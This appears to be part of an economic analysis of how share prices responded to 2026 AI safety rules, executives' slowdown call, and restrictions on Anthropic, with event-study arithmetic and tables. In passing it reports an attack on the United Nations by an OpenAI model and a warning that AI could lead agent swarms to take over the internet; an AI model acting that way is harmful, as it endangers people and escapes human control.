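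Annual reports could offer another measure of exposure to AI rules, since American law requires listed companies to describe their most significant risks. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) collected AI disclosures from more than 7,000 companies over five years, which researchers could compare with later returns. But companies have a reason to list every conceivable risk, because leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit. Measuring exposure by hiring avoids this problem. In *AI Employment and Political Risk Disclosures in Earnings Calls*, Akyildirim, Ozturk Danisman and Ongena used résumés and job postings to measure how many AI workers 929 American companies employed, then studied how this affected the political risks they disclosed. This measure identifies companies that depend on AI even if their managers never mention it, but it cannot show which of them a particular rule would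 affect.

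## American frontier AI rules and the slowdown call of September 2026

Since 2024, American politicians have announced, signed or vetoed rules aimed directly at frontier developers. Each action has a date, so share prices could in principle show what investors thought of it. None of the policy events of September 2026 brought a clear fall in AI shares. AI shares reacted most sharply that month when AI executives called for slower development, before any government had acted on the idea.

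### Laws, bills and an accord

| Date | Event | What it requires or would have required | AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047 | Safety plans, a way to shut models down and outside audits, for models costing over $100 million to train | – |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers | – |
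| December 2025 | New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | – |
| 3 September 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders announces a bill | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development | Nvidia worth 1% more on 4 September than on 27 August |
| 18 September 2026 | Newsom signs an executive order | Experts must draft tougher state rules within two months | Nvidia +1.3%, chip index +2.8% |
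| 23 September 2026 | Sanders unveils the bill | As above | Nasdaq −1.1%, Meta +1.0%, Microsoft +0.5%, Alphabet sharply down |
| 29 September 2026 | AI companies sign an accord with the White House | Voluntary safety commitments | Nasdaq −0.1%, AI hardware shares up |

The table gives no prices for the three state measures because their cost was too small to show in a price. SB 53 was the successor to SB 1047, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Even if complying cost $20 million a year, a developer worth $3 trillion would lose about 0.007% of its value, far too little for an event study to detect.

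The veto of SB 1047 looks like a better test because the bill was tougher and Newsom's decision was uncertain, but its effect on share prices was probably still too small to detect. With daily noise of 2%, a company worth $2 trillion would have to gain about 4%, or $80 billion, in a day for the result to be statistically significant. If investors had thought a veto and a signature equally likely, a gain that large would mean they expected the law to cost the company $160 billion. Audits and safety plans cost far less than that. OpenAI and Anthropic had more at stake, but they were not listed and so had no share prices to study.

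The Sanders bill would be ruinous for AI companies but is very unlikely to pass. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part is so broad that some existing models might qualify. The bill would ban superintelligence and halt development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Companies that broke the rules would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. The bill would also make it American policy to use export controls against superintelligence abroad, so Nvidia could lose foreign customers as well as domestic ones.

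Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) appeared at 12:10 p.m. on 3 September, so investors could react the same day. Nvidia ended the next day worth $5.55 trillion, up from $5.49 trillion on 27 August, according to 郑 (2026), in *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. If the bill would halve Nvidia's value, its chance of passage would have to rise by eight percentage points to cause a 4% fall, or about $220 billion. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, so the announcement probably raised its chances by much less. OpenAI's release of its Astra model the same day as the bill, noted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), could have hidden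 a small reaction.

By 23 September investors had known the main terms for almost three weeks. The Nasdaq fell that day and Alphabet lost nearly 940 billion yuan (well over $100 billion) in market value, according to 21世纪经济报道's *谷歌市值一夜跌近9400亿元，美股存储芯片下挫，金银油集体拉升* (2026). But Meta and Microsoft rose, and a pause in all advanced AI development would give investors no obvious reason to sell Alphabet and buy Meta.

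Newsom's order was the first official action after the executives' warnings. Remsburg (2026) says in the investment newsletter *Did California Hit the “Kill Switch” On the AI Trade?* that the new rules could include outside safety reviews and a compulsory "kill switch" for emergencies. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, rose 2.78% that Friday, according to *美股收评*, a market-close report by the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. The order may have come too late to affect Friday's trading, but investors showed no alarm on Monday either. The Nasdaq rose 599 points, or 2.3%, to a record, and Venema (2026), in *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High*, attributes the surge in chip shares to Meta's new AI agent. On the same Monday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea of a federal "liability shield" for AI developers, which should have disappointed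 any investors hoping for one.

The White House accord is not safety regulation as defined here, because its commitments are voluntary. On the day of the signing, Lumentum, which makes optical parts for data centres, rose by more than 5% and the chip company Marvell by more than 4% (界面, *美股三大指数均小幅收跌，AI硬件股普涨*, 2026). Investors may have been relieved that the government had chosen voluntary measures. But the rise may have been only a rebound, because shares had fallen the day before on news of the war with Iran and of an attack on the United Nations by an OpenAI model (Dittman, *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*, 2026).

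### The call for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the development of their most capable models. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. His proposals included outside evaluation of models, shared safety standards and coordinated global rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed that development should slow.

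The slowdown call was a better event to study than any of the laws because it came as a surprise while markets were closed, and a real slowdown would affect far more revenue than a reporting duty. But it was not a rule, and President Trump dismissed the need for one. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) reports that he wrote on Monday that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Investors therefore had to judge whether companies would slow down by agreement, and whether governments might later force them to.

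Some reports of Monday's trading give morning prices and others give closing prices, so the table separates the two. The first column comes from 钛媒体's *美股“科技七巨头”盘初涨跌不一，英伟达跌超3%*, and the second from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). The closing prices for the cloud companies come from 钛媒体's *美股收评*, and those for the chip companies from 郑.

| Company | Just after opening | Late morning | Close |
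|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.57% | Down more than 3% | −3.36% |
| AMD | – | Down 5% to 6% | −4.40% |
| Broadcom | – | – | −4.77% |
| Micron | – | – | −5.25% |
| ASML | – | – | −7.25% |
| Alphabet | +1.27% | Up almost 2% | +3.22% |
| Meta | +1.35% | Up about 1.4% | +2.71% |
| Microsoft | +0.36% | +1.6% | +1.97% |
| Amazon | −2.32% | Down about 1.6% | −1.26% |

Nvidia lost $176.6 billion in market value, but smaller suppliers lost a larger share of theirs. Corning, which makes optical fibre, fell by more than 13%, and the European chip suppliers Soitec and Aixtron fell by 12.6% and 11.2%. In Tokyo, SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7%. SpaceX, the only one of the three developers with listed shares at the time, lost 2%.

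Nvidia's fall would not be statistically significant on its own. The S&P 500 fell by 0.48%, so if Nvidia normally moves 1.5 times as much as the market, its abnormal return was about −2.6%, hardly more than its usual daily movement. The pattern across companies is much stronger evidence that investors were reacting to the weekend's news. Chip and optical suppliers fell together while three of the four largest cloud and AI spenders rose, and those three gained more as the day went on.

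### Why buyers gained when suppliers lost

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. If AI keeps improving rapidly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop building and "digest what they have". Nvidia would then lose sales, while its customers would keep their revenue and spend less. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which caused its cash flow to surge.

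Whether the buyer's value rises depends on how much growth it gives up. For example, a cloud company that generates $150 billion in cash and spends $120 billion of it on data centres has $30 billion left, which is worth $1.5 trillion if investors require a 10% return and expect growth of 8% a year. If the company halves its spending, it has $90 billion left, which is worth $1.8 trillion at 5% growth and $1.5 trillion at 4%. If growth falls below 4%, the company loses value. The gains at Alphabet and Microsoft therefore suggest that some investors thought the last data centres on the companies' plans would not earn back their cost.

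The same reasoning helps explain why ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, fell more than Nvidia. Demand for such machines depends on how fast chip production grows. Suppose factories can make 100 chips, plan to add capacity for 20 more this year, and need to replace machines that make 5. They will buy enough machines to make 25 chips. If they decide to add capacity for only 10 more, they will buy enough to make 15. Machine purchases would then be 40% lower than planned, while chip capacity would be only 8% lower, at 110 instead of 120.

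Amazon fits this account less well, because it spends as heavily on data centres as the others but lost value. Higher petrol prices leave shoppers with less money, which may have hurt Amazon's retail business.

Other companies gained for reasons more directly tied to a slowdown. Autodesk rose by 7.8%, Intuit by 5.5% and Adobe by 5.3%, according to Choe. Investors had sold shares in these software companies for fear that AI would replace their products, and slower progress would give the companies more time to adapt. APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta gained 12% to 14%. These gains are easier to explain by the danger Amodei described than by the proposed remedy, since customers will buy more protection if they expect more AI attacks. The day's returns therefore reflect both the prospect of slower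 AI development and the possibility that AI is more dangerous than investors had thought.

### How seriously investors took it

Luria doubted that the slowdown was real. The laboratories had not announced a moratorium on training, and in Luria's view either all of them would slow down or none would. Dan Ives, the analyst who had commented on Facebook's fine, argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. Ives added that Chinese companies would not slow either, and that one of them, Z.AI, had raised $5 billion that weekend. Nvidia might then sell as many chips as before, but to different customers.

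Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, called the debate a significant new risk for chip companies but did not expect a major slowdown, because leading laboratories had just begun large new investments in infrastructure. He added that chip companies could meet investors' expectations only if data centre construction went very well, so even modest cuts could hurt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the panic had created a false choice between rapid innovation and safety. Huang has an obvious interest in that view, but slower progress in capability need not mean fewer chips, because companies also need them to run existing models and test for safety.

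The size of Nvidia's fall is consistent with these doubts. If investors thought a real slowdown would halve Nvidia's value, an abnormal return of −2.6% implies that they raised the probability of a slowdown by only about five percentage points. If they thought it would cut Nvidia's value by 20%, the increase was 13 points. The price alone is not enough to determine whether investors saw a small chance of a large loss or a larger chance of a smaller one.

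Other news probably also contributed to the market's overall loss that day. Brent crude oil neared $110 a barrel in the morning and ended 1% higher at $105.68, after an attack shut an important Saudi pipeline. The yield on ten-year American government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates on Wednesday. The Nasdaq recovered more than half of its early 1.3% fall as oil prices eased.

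Interest rates do not explain the split. The ten-year yield ended the day at 4.98%, only 0.02 percentage points above Friday's close. Adding that to the discount rate of a company with 5% growth, such as the one in our first example, lowers its value by 0.4%, far too little to explain the losses at chip suppliers. Higher rates should also have hurt software companies, which rose. SoftBank is a different case because Altman said that weekend that OpenAI would probably not list its shares until 2027. That would delay SoftBank's chance to sell its stake, even if OpenAI's business were unaffected.

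### The weeks before and after

Nvidia's shares had started falling before Amodei's essay appeared. 郑 reports that they fell 8.32% over the five trading days after 4 September. The American market was closed on 7 September for Labor Day, so the fifth of those days was 14 September. Nvidia had already lost about 5% in the four trading days before the executives' call.

| Date in 2026 | Nvidia's market capitalisation |
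|---|---|
| 27 August | $5.49 trillion |
| 4 September | $5.55 trillion |
| 11 September | $5.26 trillion |
| 14 September | $5.08 trillion |
| Around 1 October | About $5.7 trillion (record) |
| 30 October | $4.93 trillion |

Anticipation may explain part of the earlier loss. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned with a warning that AI might kill everyone, and Remsburg blames that warning, rather than Amodei's essay, for the sell-off. But Choe notes that AI shares had been under pressure for some time because investors thought they had risen too far. An event study limited to 14 September would miss any earlier reaction to the safety debate, while one that began on 4 September would also include the effects of oil, interest rates and high valuations.

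The Nasdaq fell another 0.84% on Tuesday 15 September, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributes to the expected rise in interest rates. But by Friday the index was 0.72% higher than a week earlier. Nvidia's market value then rose to a record of about $5.7 trillion around the start of October, 12% higher than on 14 September.

Investors may have concluded that nobody was going to slow down. Luke Lango, a technology investor quoted by Remsburg, came back from a conference that week convinced that companies would release their models more cautiously but keep spending on chips and data centres. Lango sells investment advice and was recommending AI shares, so he had an interest in this view, but the recovery in chip shares fits it. The first reaction may still have been right, because good news such as Meta's new agent also raised chip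 shares, and Nvidia might have risen further without the call for a slowdown.

### The data centre sell-off in November

AI shares fell much further on 5 November, after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reports that the S&P 500 had its worst day since April 2025 and that the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, lost about $2.3 trillion.

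| | 14 September | 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −4.4% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −9.3% |
| AMD | −4.4% | −17.3% |
| Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | +2.0% to +3.2% | −2% to −4% |
| Amazon | −1.3% | −2% to −4% |

Limits on data centres differ from safety rules for AI models because they apply however safe the models are, and a developer cannot satisfy them with better testing. Opposition to data centres has more to do with their effects on the environment and surrounding areas than with model safety. In a poll that Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier.

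A legal limit also affects the cloud companies differently from a slowdown. According to Luria, a slowdown saves them money because they no longer need new data centres. Under a legal limit, they may still have customers waiting but no permission to build. That could explain why Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft gained in September and lost in November. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends on rapid expansion, lost 9.8%, and GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment to data centres, lost 7.5%.

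However, the three companies lost less than the S&P 500 on both days. Assuming again that Nvidia moves 1.5 times as much as the market, its abnormal return on 5 November was −2.7%, almost the same as on 14 September. This calculation leaves out much of what happened, because AI companies are a large part of the index. If they make up a third of it and fall by 9%, they pull the index down by 3%, and the abnormal return excludes that decline.

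The timing also weakens the case that the votes caused the sell-off. Americans voted on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the Dow Jones index rose by 3%, its best performance after a midterm election since 1982. The main results were known by then, although investors might have needed another day to understand them. Ordinary economic news does not explain the sell-off either, since fewer Americans had filed for unemployment benefits and the ten-year yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84%. AMD's loss was almost twice Nvidia's, a difference that a limit on data centres would not obviously cause. Investors had been worrying about the scale of AI spending since at least October, and the votes may only have given them a reason to sell.

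## Anthropic's valuation under government restrictions in 2026

A restriction on AI models affects only part of Microsoft's or Nvidia's business, but nearly all of Anthropic's. In 2026 the American government restricted Anthropic twice, while the company kept campaigning for stricter AI rules. Its valuation still rose about fourfold between February and its listing in November. Revenue grew almost as fast, so the rise alone does not show whether the restrictions cost shareholders anything.

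### The Pentagon dispute and the June export controls

The first restriction punished Anthropic for a safety commitment. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave the company until that Friday to agree, according to *Anthropic has solved alignment* (2026), a LessWrong post. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies for national defence, and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would in effect blacklist it.

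After Anthropic held out, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon applied the designation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

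The second restriction was closer to safety regulation because it responded to a danger in the product. On 12 June, after reports of a safety weakness, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both for all users, including Americans. The department lifted the controls around 30 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence on value |
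|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic raises $30 billion | $380 billion |
| Late February | Pentagon ultimatum; Trump's order to federal agencies | – |
| 1 June | Anthropic submits a confidential draft prospectus | – |
| 12 June | Export controls begin | – |
| Around 30 June | Export controls end | Net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, mostly from convertible notes |
| August and September | Anthropic wins in one court and loses in another | Net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, mostly from convertible notes |
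| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus | – |
| 19 November | Shares begin trading | About $1.5 trillion at the offering price |

The direct cost of the June suspension was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day. Losing all revenue for 18 days would have cost about $2.3 billion, or 0.15% of a $1.5 trillion valuation. The true loss was probably smaller because Anthropic also sold other models. But if investors came to expect such a suspension every year, they would have to allow for losing up to 5% of annual revenue each time. Profits would fall by a larger percentage because Anthropic would still have to pay for its computers.

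### What the convertible notes reveal

Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and the company may have to record the increase as a loss. If investors lend $10 billion and can exchange the notes for shares now worth $30 billion, the company may record a $20 billion loss even though it has paid out nothing.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 but an operating loss of only $693 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the large net loss came from the rising value of Anthropic's own shares. An S-1 is the prospectus a company files before first selling shares to the American public. The third-quarter loss of $23.3 billion had mostly the same cause, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

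Anthropic's estimated value seems to have kept rising after the export controls ended. But the accounts value the notes only at the end of each quarter, and the controls began and ended in the last three weeks of June. The accounts would therefore not show a sharp fall on 12 June if the value recovered by the end of the month. These values are also estimates, because the shares had no market price before November.

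Prediction markets, in which people bet on Anthropic's value, came closer to providing a daily price. Mowshowitz reports that the valuation they implied fell about 4% when the third-quarter revenue figure came out. A researcher could look for a similar move around 12 June, as Snowberg and colleagues did for the 2004 election. However, prices in a market with few traders can move for no good reason.

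### Value and revenue grew together

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives revenue figures from which one can compare Anthropic's value with its sales:

| | Value | Revenue that quarter, times four | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February round, first-quarter revenue | $380 billion | $18.9 billion | 20 |
| November offering, third-quarter revenue | $1.5 trillion | $67.8 billion | 22 |

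Investors paid about the same for each dollar of revenue in November as in February. They usually pay less when growth slows, and Anthropic's quarterly growth had fallen from 144% to 47%. A large discount for government restrictions is therefore hard to see in these figures, but there could easily be a moderate one. For example, Anthropic might have been worth 10% more, or $1.65 trillion, without the restrictions. Its value would then have risen 4.3-fold since February instead of 3.9-fold, and nobody can predict such a company's growth precisely enough to detect that difference.

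The cause of the slowdown in growth is unclear. It came right after the June suspension, which may have driven some customers to rivals permanently. A permanent loss of 1% of revenue would reduce a value of $1.5 trillion by about $15 billion, far more than the suspension cost. But Mowshowitz blames weaker models, stronger competition from OpenAI and customers' concerns about how Anthropic retains data, and adds that some people think demand is seasonally low in those months. Anthropic also recorded an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it attributes mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

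OpenAI is the obvious comparison, since the Pentagon's designation and the June controls applied only to Anthropic. But with only two companies to compare, any difference in valuation could come from a better model or a scandal. OpenAI may also have gained customers that Anthropic lost, in which case the comparison would exaggerate how much the restrictions reduced Anthropic's valuation.

### The first weeks of trading

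Anthropic sold shares in its initial public offering at $83, about 12% above the middle of the range it had estimated a few days earlier. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, gave that range as $70 to $78 a share. The offering and a private placement together raised $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

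The resulting value of $1.5 trillion was still below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. OpenAI also had to lower the valuation it was seeking from private investors, to $1.25 trillion, so a cause that affected both companies, such as the sell-off in AI shares that month, is more likely to explain most of the gap than Anthropic's disputes with the government. The disputes may still have led investors to lower their estimates.

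Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, as American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next week they fell as low as $73.85. By 3 December, about ten days after that low, they had risen 61% to $118.86.

每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) puts Anthropic's market capitalisation at $1.57 trillion at its record share price. This looks like a rise of only 5% from the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offering, although the share price had risen by 43%. The two valuations must use different share counts, which can easily happen when a company has several classes of stock. Using the share count behind the $1.5 trillion figure, Anthropic would have been worth about $2.15 trillion.

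On Monday 30 November, Amodei published a proposal for federal oversight of frontier developers, including outside testing, audits and limits on the speed of development. Anthropic's shares were up 11.4% by early that afternoon, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026), and closed 15.9% higher at $106.45, their highest close so far. The Nasdaq Composite rose only 1.45%. On its face, the gain suggests that investors welcome regulation.

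If Anthropic's shares normally move twice as much as the Nasdaq, the abnormal return was about 13%, or more than $200 billion. An essay cannot plausibly explain a gain that large. Even if it raised the chance of such a law by five percentage points, the law would have to be worth more than $4 trillion to Anthropic, about twice the company's total value. The shares had also risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, before the proposal appeared (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks, too short a time to establish how its shares normally move.

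The Pentagon case could provide a cleaner test, because the rehearing decision would come on a specific day and mainly affect one company. But if Anthropic's shares typically move 5% a day for unexplained reasons, the decision would have to change the company's value by about 10%, or at least $150 billion, to be statistically significant. If federal agencies would have supplied 2% of Anthropic's future profits, losing all of that business would reduce its value by only $30 billion.

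### What the prospectus says about regulation

Anthropic devotes about 94 pages of its roughly 300-page prospectus to risks. It warns investors that its views on AI policy could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the forms this could take: investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic also says export controls could return. It still expects to keep supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

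The dispute with the Pentagon could also hurt sales to private companies. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns of "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and says customers may delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic might welcome tighter regulation in the West, but it also sees a risk that competitors in less regulated regions could then innovate and grow faster, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026).

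The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are not good evidence of what it expects regulation to cost, because companies list even remote risks to avoid lawsuits and rarely attach probabilities to them. Investors who buy in an American public offering can sue over an important omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If a risk has a 1% chance of halving the value of $80 billion of newly sold shares, omitting it could expose the company to $400 million in expected claims, while disclosing it takes only a paragraph. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that warnings about policy changes are routine, especially among government contractors.

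The length of the warnings is no better a measure. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus and 15,600 in Meta's. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has 50,400, and few people consider quantum computers a threat to human survival.

In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI, a threshold that can trigger additional safeguards. On 10 November, it declared that it had. This gave investors who had treated the safety policy as a distant constraint reason to reconsider it, but a week and a half later investors still paid more than the expected price for the shares.

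### Whether Anthropic would slow down alone

Amodei had called in September for slower development, so investors needed to know whether Anthropic would slow down without its competitors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company even if its competitors did not, but would adopt the rest of its slowdown proposals only if the whole industry did.

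Whether a pause applies to the whole industry or only to Anthropic makes a large difference to shareholders. If the whole industry paused for a year and every company resumed where it had left off, Anthropic would lose about 9% of its value at a 10% discount rate, less whatever it saved on computing. If Anthropic paused alone, it could also lose its customers.

Anthropic's contracts make a pause even harder. It has signed computing and infrastructure commitments worth $895 billion, which Rijo says cover the next two decades. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mills notes that some of the contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls. With these commitments, Anthropic can afford audits far more easily than a year without new models.

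*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an online newsletter, reports that Anthropic removed a promise to pause from its safety policy on 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, and replaced it with nonbinding goals, risk reports and some outside review. An investor who believed the original promise should have valued the shares more highly after its removal, unless the promise also prevented accidents or attracted customers. But many investors may already have assumed that Anthropic would never keep it.

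### SpaceX and OpenAI

Anthropic's warnings would be more informative if investors could compare them with those of its closest rivals. OpenAI announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus (Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), so its risk factors won't be useful evidence until it publishes them. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that both companies called in June for a global slowdown while filing to list their shares and releasing new flagship models, so OpenAI has as much reason as Anthropic to explain how it would reconcile a slowdown with those plans.

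SpaceX had to publish its warnings before it listed in June. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such "existential extremes" in its risk factors, which implies that SpaceX did not go as far. This does not show that SpaceX's AI is safer, because SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellites, and Anthropic has spoken publicly about human extinction for years, so it would take a greater legal risk by omitting the subject. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and shareholders could quote that figure in court.

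### Do safety commitments raise or lower the value?

The commercial case for safety is that businesses want an AI supplier they can trust with their code and customer data. Anthropic's refusal to give in to the Pentagon may have convinced some of them that it keeps its promises. By 30 September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million. Net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent before, was about 900%. Customers as a group evidently did not leave after the designation, but these figures do not show whether they stayed because they trusted Anthropic or because Claude writes good code.

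Safety work can also protect Anthropic itself, and lowering the chance of a bankrupting accident by one percentage point is worth about $15 billion to shareholders. Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may not be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident, so customers and insurers will not bear all of that risk. Yet shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. An accident that did $10 trillion of damage would cost them at most about a fifth of that, so they have less reason to pay for safety than everyone else does.

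Rules that bind the whole industry could be worth more to Anthropic than its voluntary commitments. It already pays for testing and evaluators, so a law requiring every company to do the same would raise its rivals' costs more than its own. Chen and colleagues found the same advantage for companies with experience of European law. The advantage disappears if the law doesn't cover the strongest rivals.

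The Pentagon dispute supports the opposing case, because a company with fewer scruples would have kept its government customers and avoided the lawsuit. Anthropic's structure also limits what shareholders can do if they think it is spending too much on safety. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of others it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

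Analysts at the financial data company PitchBook (2026) saw more downside than upside in this structure. Before the prospectus came out, they scored Anthropic's governance 8.0 and thought the final score could be anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range of any item they assessed. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If so, the trust may not cost shareholders much or make Anthropic much safer.

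*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes how Anthropic loosened its safety commitments as its value rose. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, after the company replaced numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later. This history is equally consistent with investors rewarding weaker commitments and with investors ignoring the policy and watching revenue, which grew twelvefold in a year.

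## Whether safety rules move frontier development to other countries

Anthropic told investors that if Western governments tighten their AI rules, competitors in less regulated regions could grow faster. Opponents of regulation often go further and argue that strict rules would drive frontier development abroad, leaving a country without the industry or any control over its risks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage", or moving to where rules are looser, will take AI development to countries with minimal oversight. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI* (2025) uses the shipping term "flags of convenience" for a wave of countries offering low taxes and simple rules for AI.

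The argument needs four premises:

1. Safety rules lower the returns that investors expect from AI development.
2. Capital goes where expected returns are higher.
3. Frontier development can move.
4. Some country with looser rules will host it.

Whether a rule lowers expected returns depends on the rule. European start-ups closed fewer funding deals after the GDPR, and new medical device companies appeared when the FDA stopped requiring its strictest approval for some products. Abiri argues that investment flows towards regulated markets, and cites Britain's regulatory sandbox, in which financial companies test products under supervision. Participants raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise capital. But the sandbox also shortened the wait for authorisation by 40%, so these figures may reflect quick approval more than strict rules.

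### Five things that could move

Few people doubt that investors move money to where returns are higher, but a country can lose investment and still keep its engineers. The evidence differs depending on what might move, such as money or engineers, and much of it is about start-ups.

| What might move | Evidence | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | American-only venture rounds in exposed European industries fell by about a fifth after the GDPR | Start-ups |
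| Headquarters | 3.3% to 4.3% of venture-backed start-ups moved theirs | Start-ups |
| Product launches | Apple and Meta kept AI models out of Europe | Large technology companies |
| Research staff | 71 companies with headquarters abroad kept their technical staff in the EU | Start-ups and young companies |
| Model training | Copyright law gives developers a reason to train outside the EU | Frontier developers |

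The figures on investment and headquarters are a poor guide to whether frontier developers would move. Start-ups leave Europe mainly to reach investors and customers, which OpenAI and Anthropic already have. A start-up can also put itself under an American parent company with some paperwork, whereas Anthropic has $895 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments.

Founders also think about leaving countries with light AI rules. Britain has no general AI law like the EU's, yet Abiri cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up network, in which 43% of British founders were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Tech Nation pointed to shortages of capital and specialised staff.

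Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold report in *AI regulation* that Apple and Meta decided not to release their latest AI models in Europe because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". That phrase also covers privacy and competition law, so it does not show that safety rules were the reason. When a company withholds a product, it loses European sales and Europeans lose the product, but its developers stay where they were.

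A delayed launch costs the company much less. Suppose Europe would supply 20% of the profit from a model that sells steadily for two years. If the company launches there six months late, it loses a quarter of the European profit, or 5% of the total.

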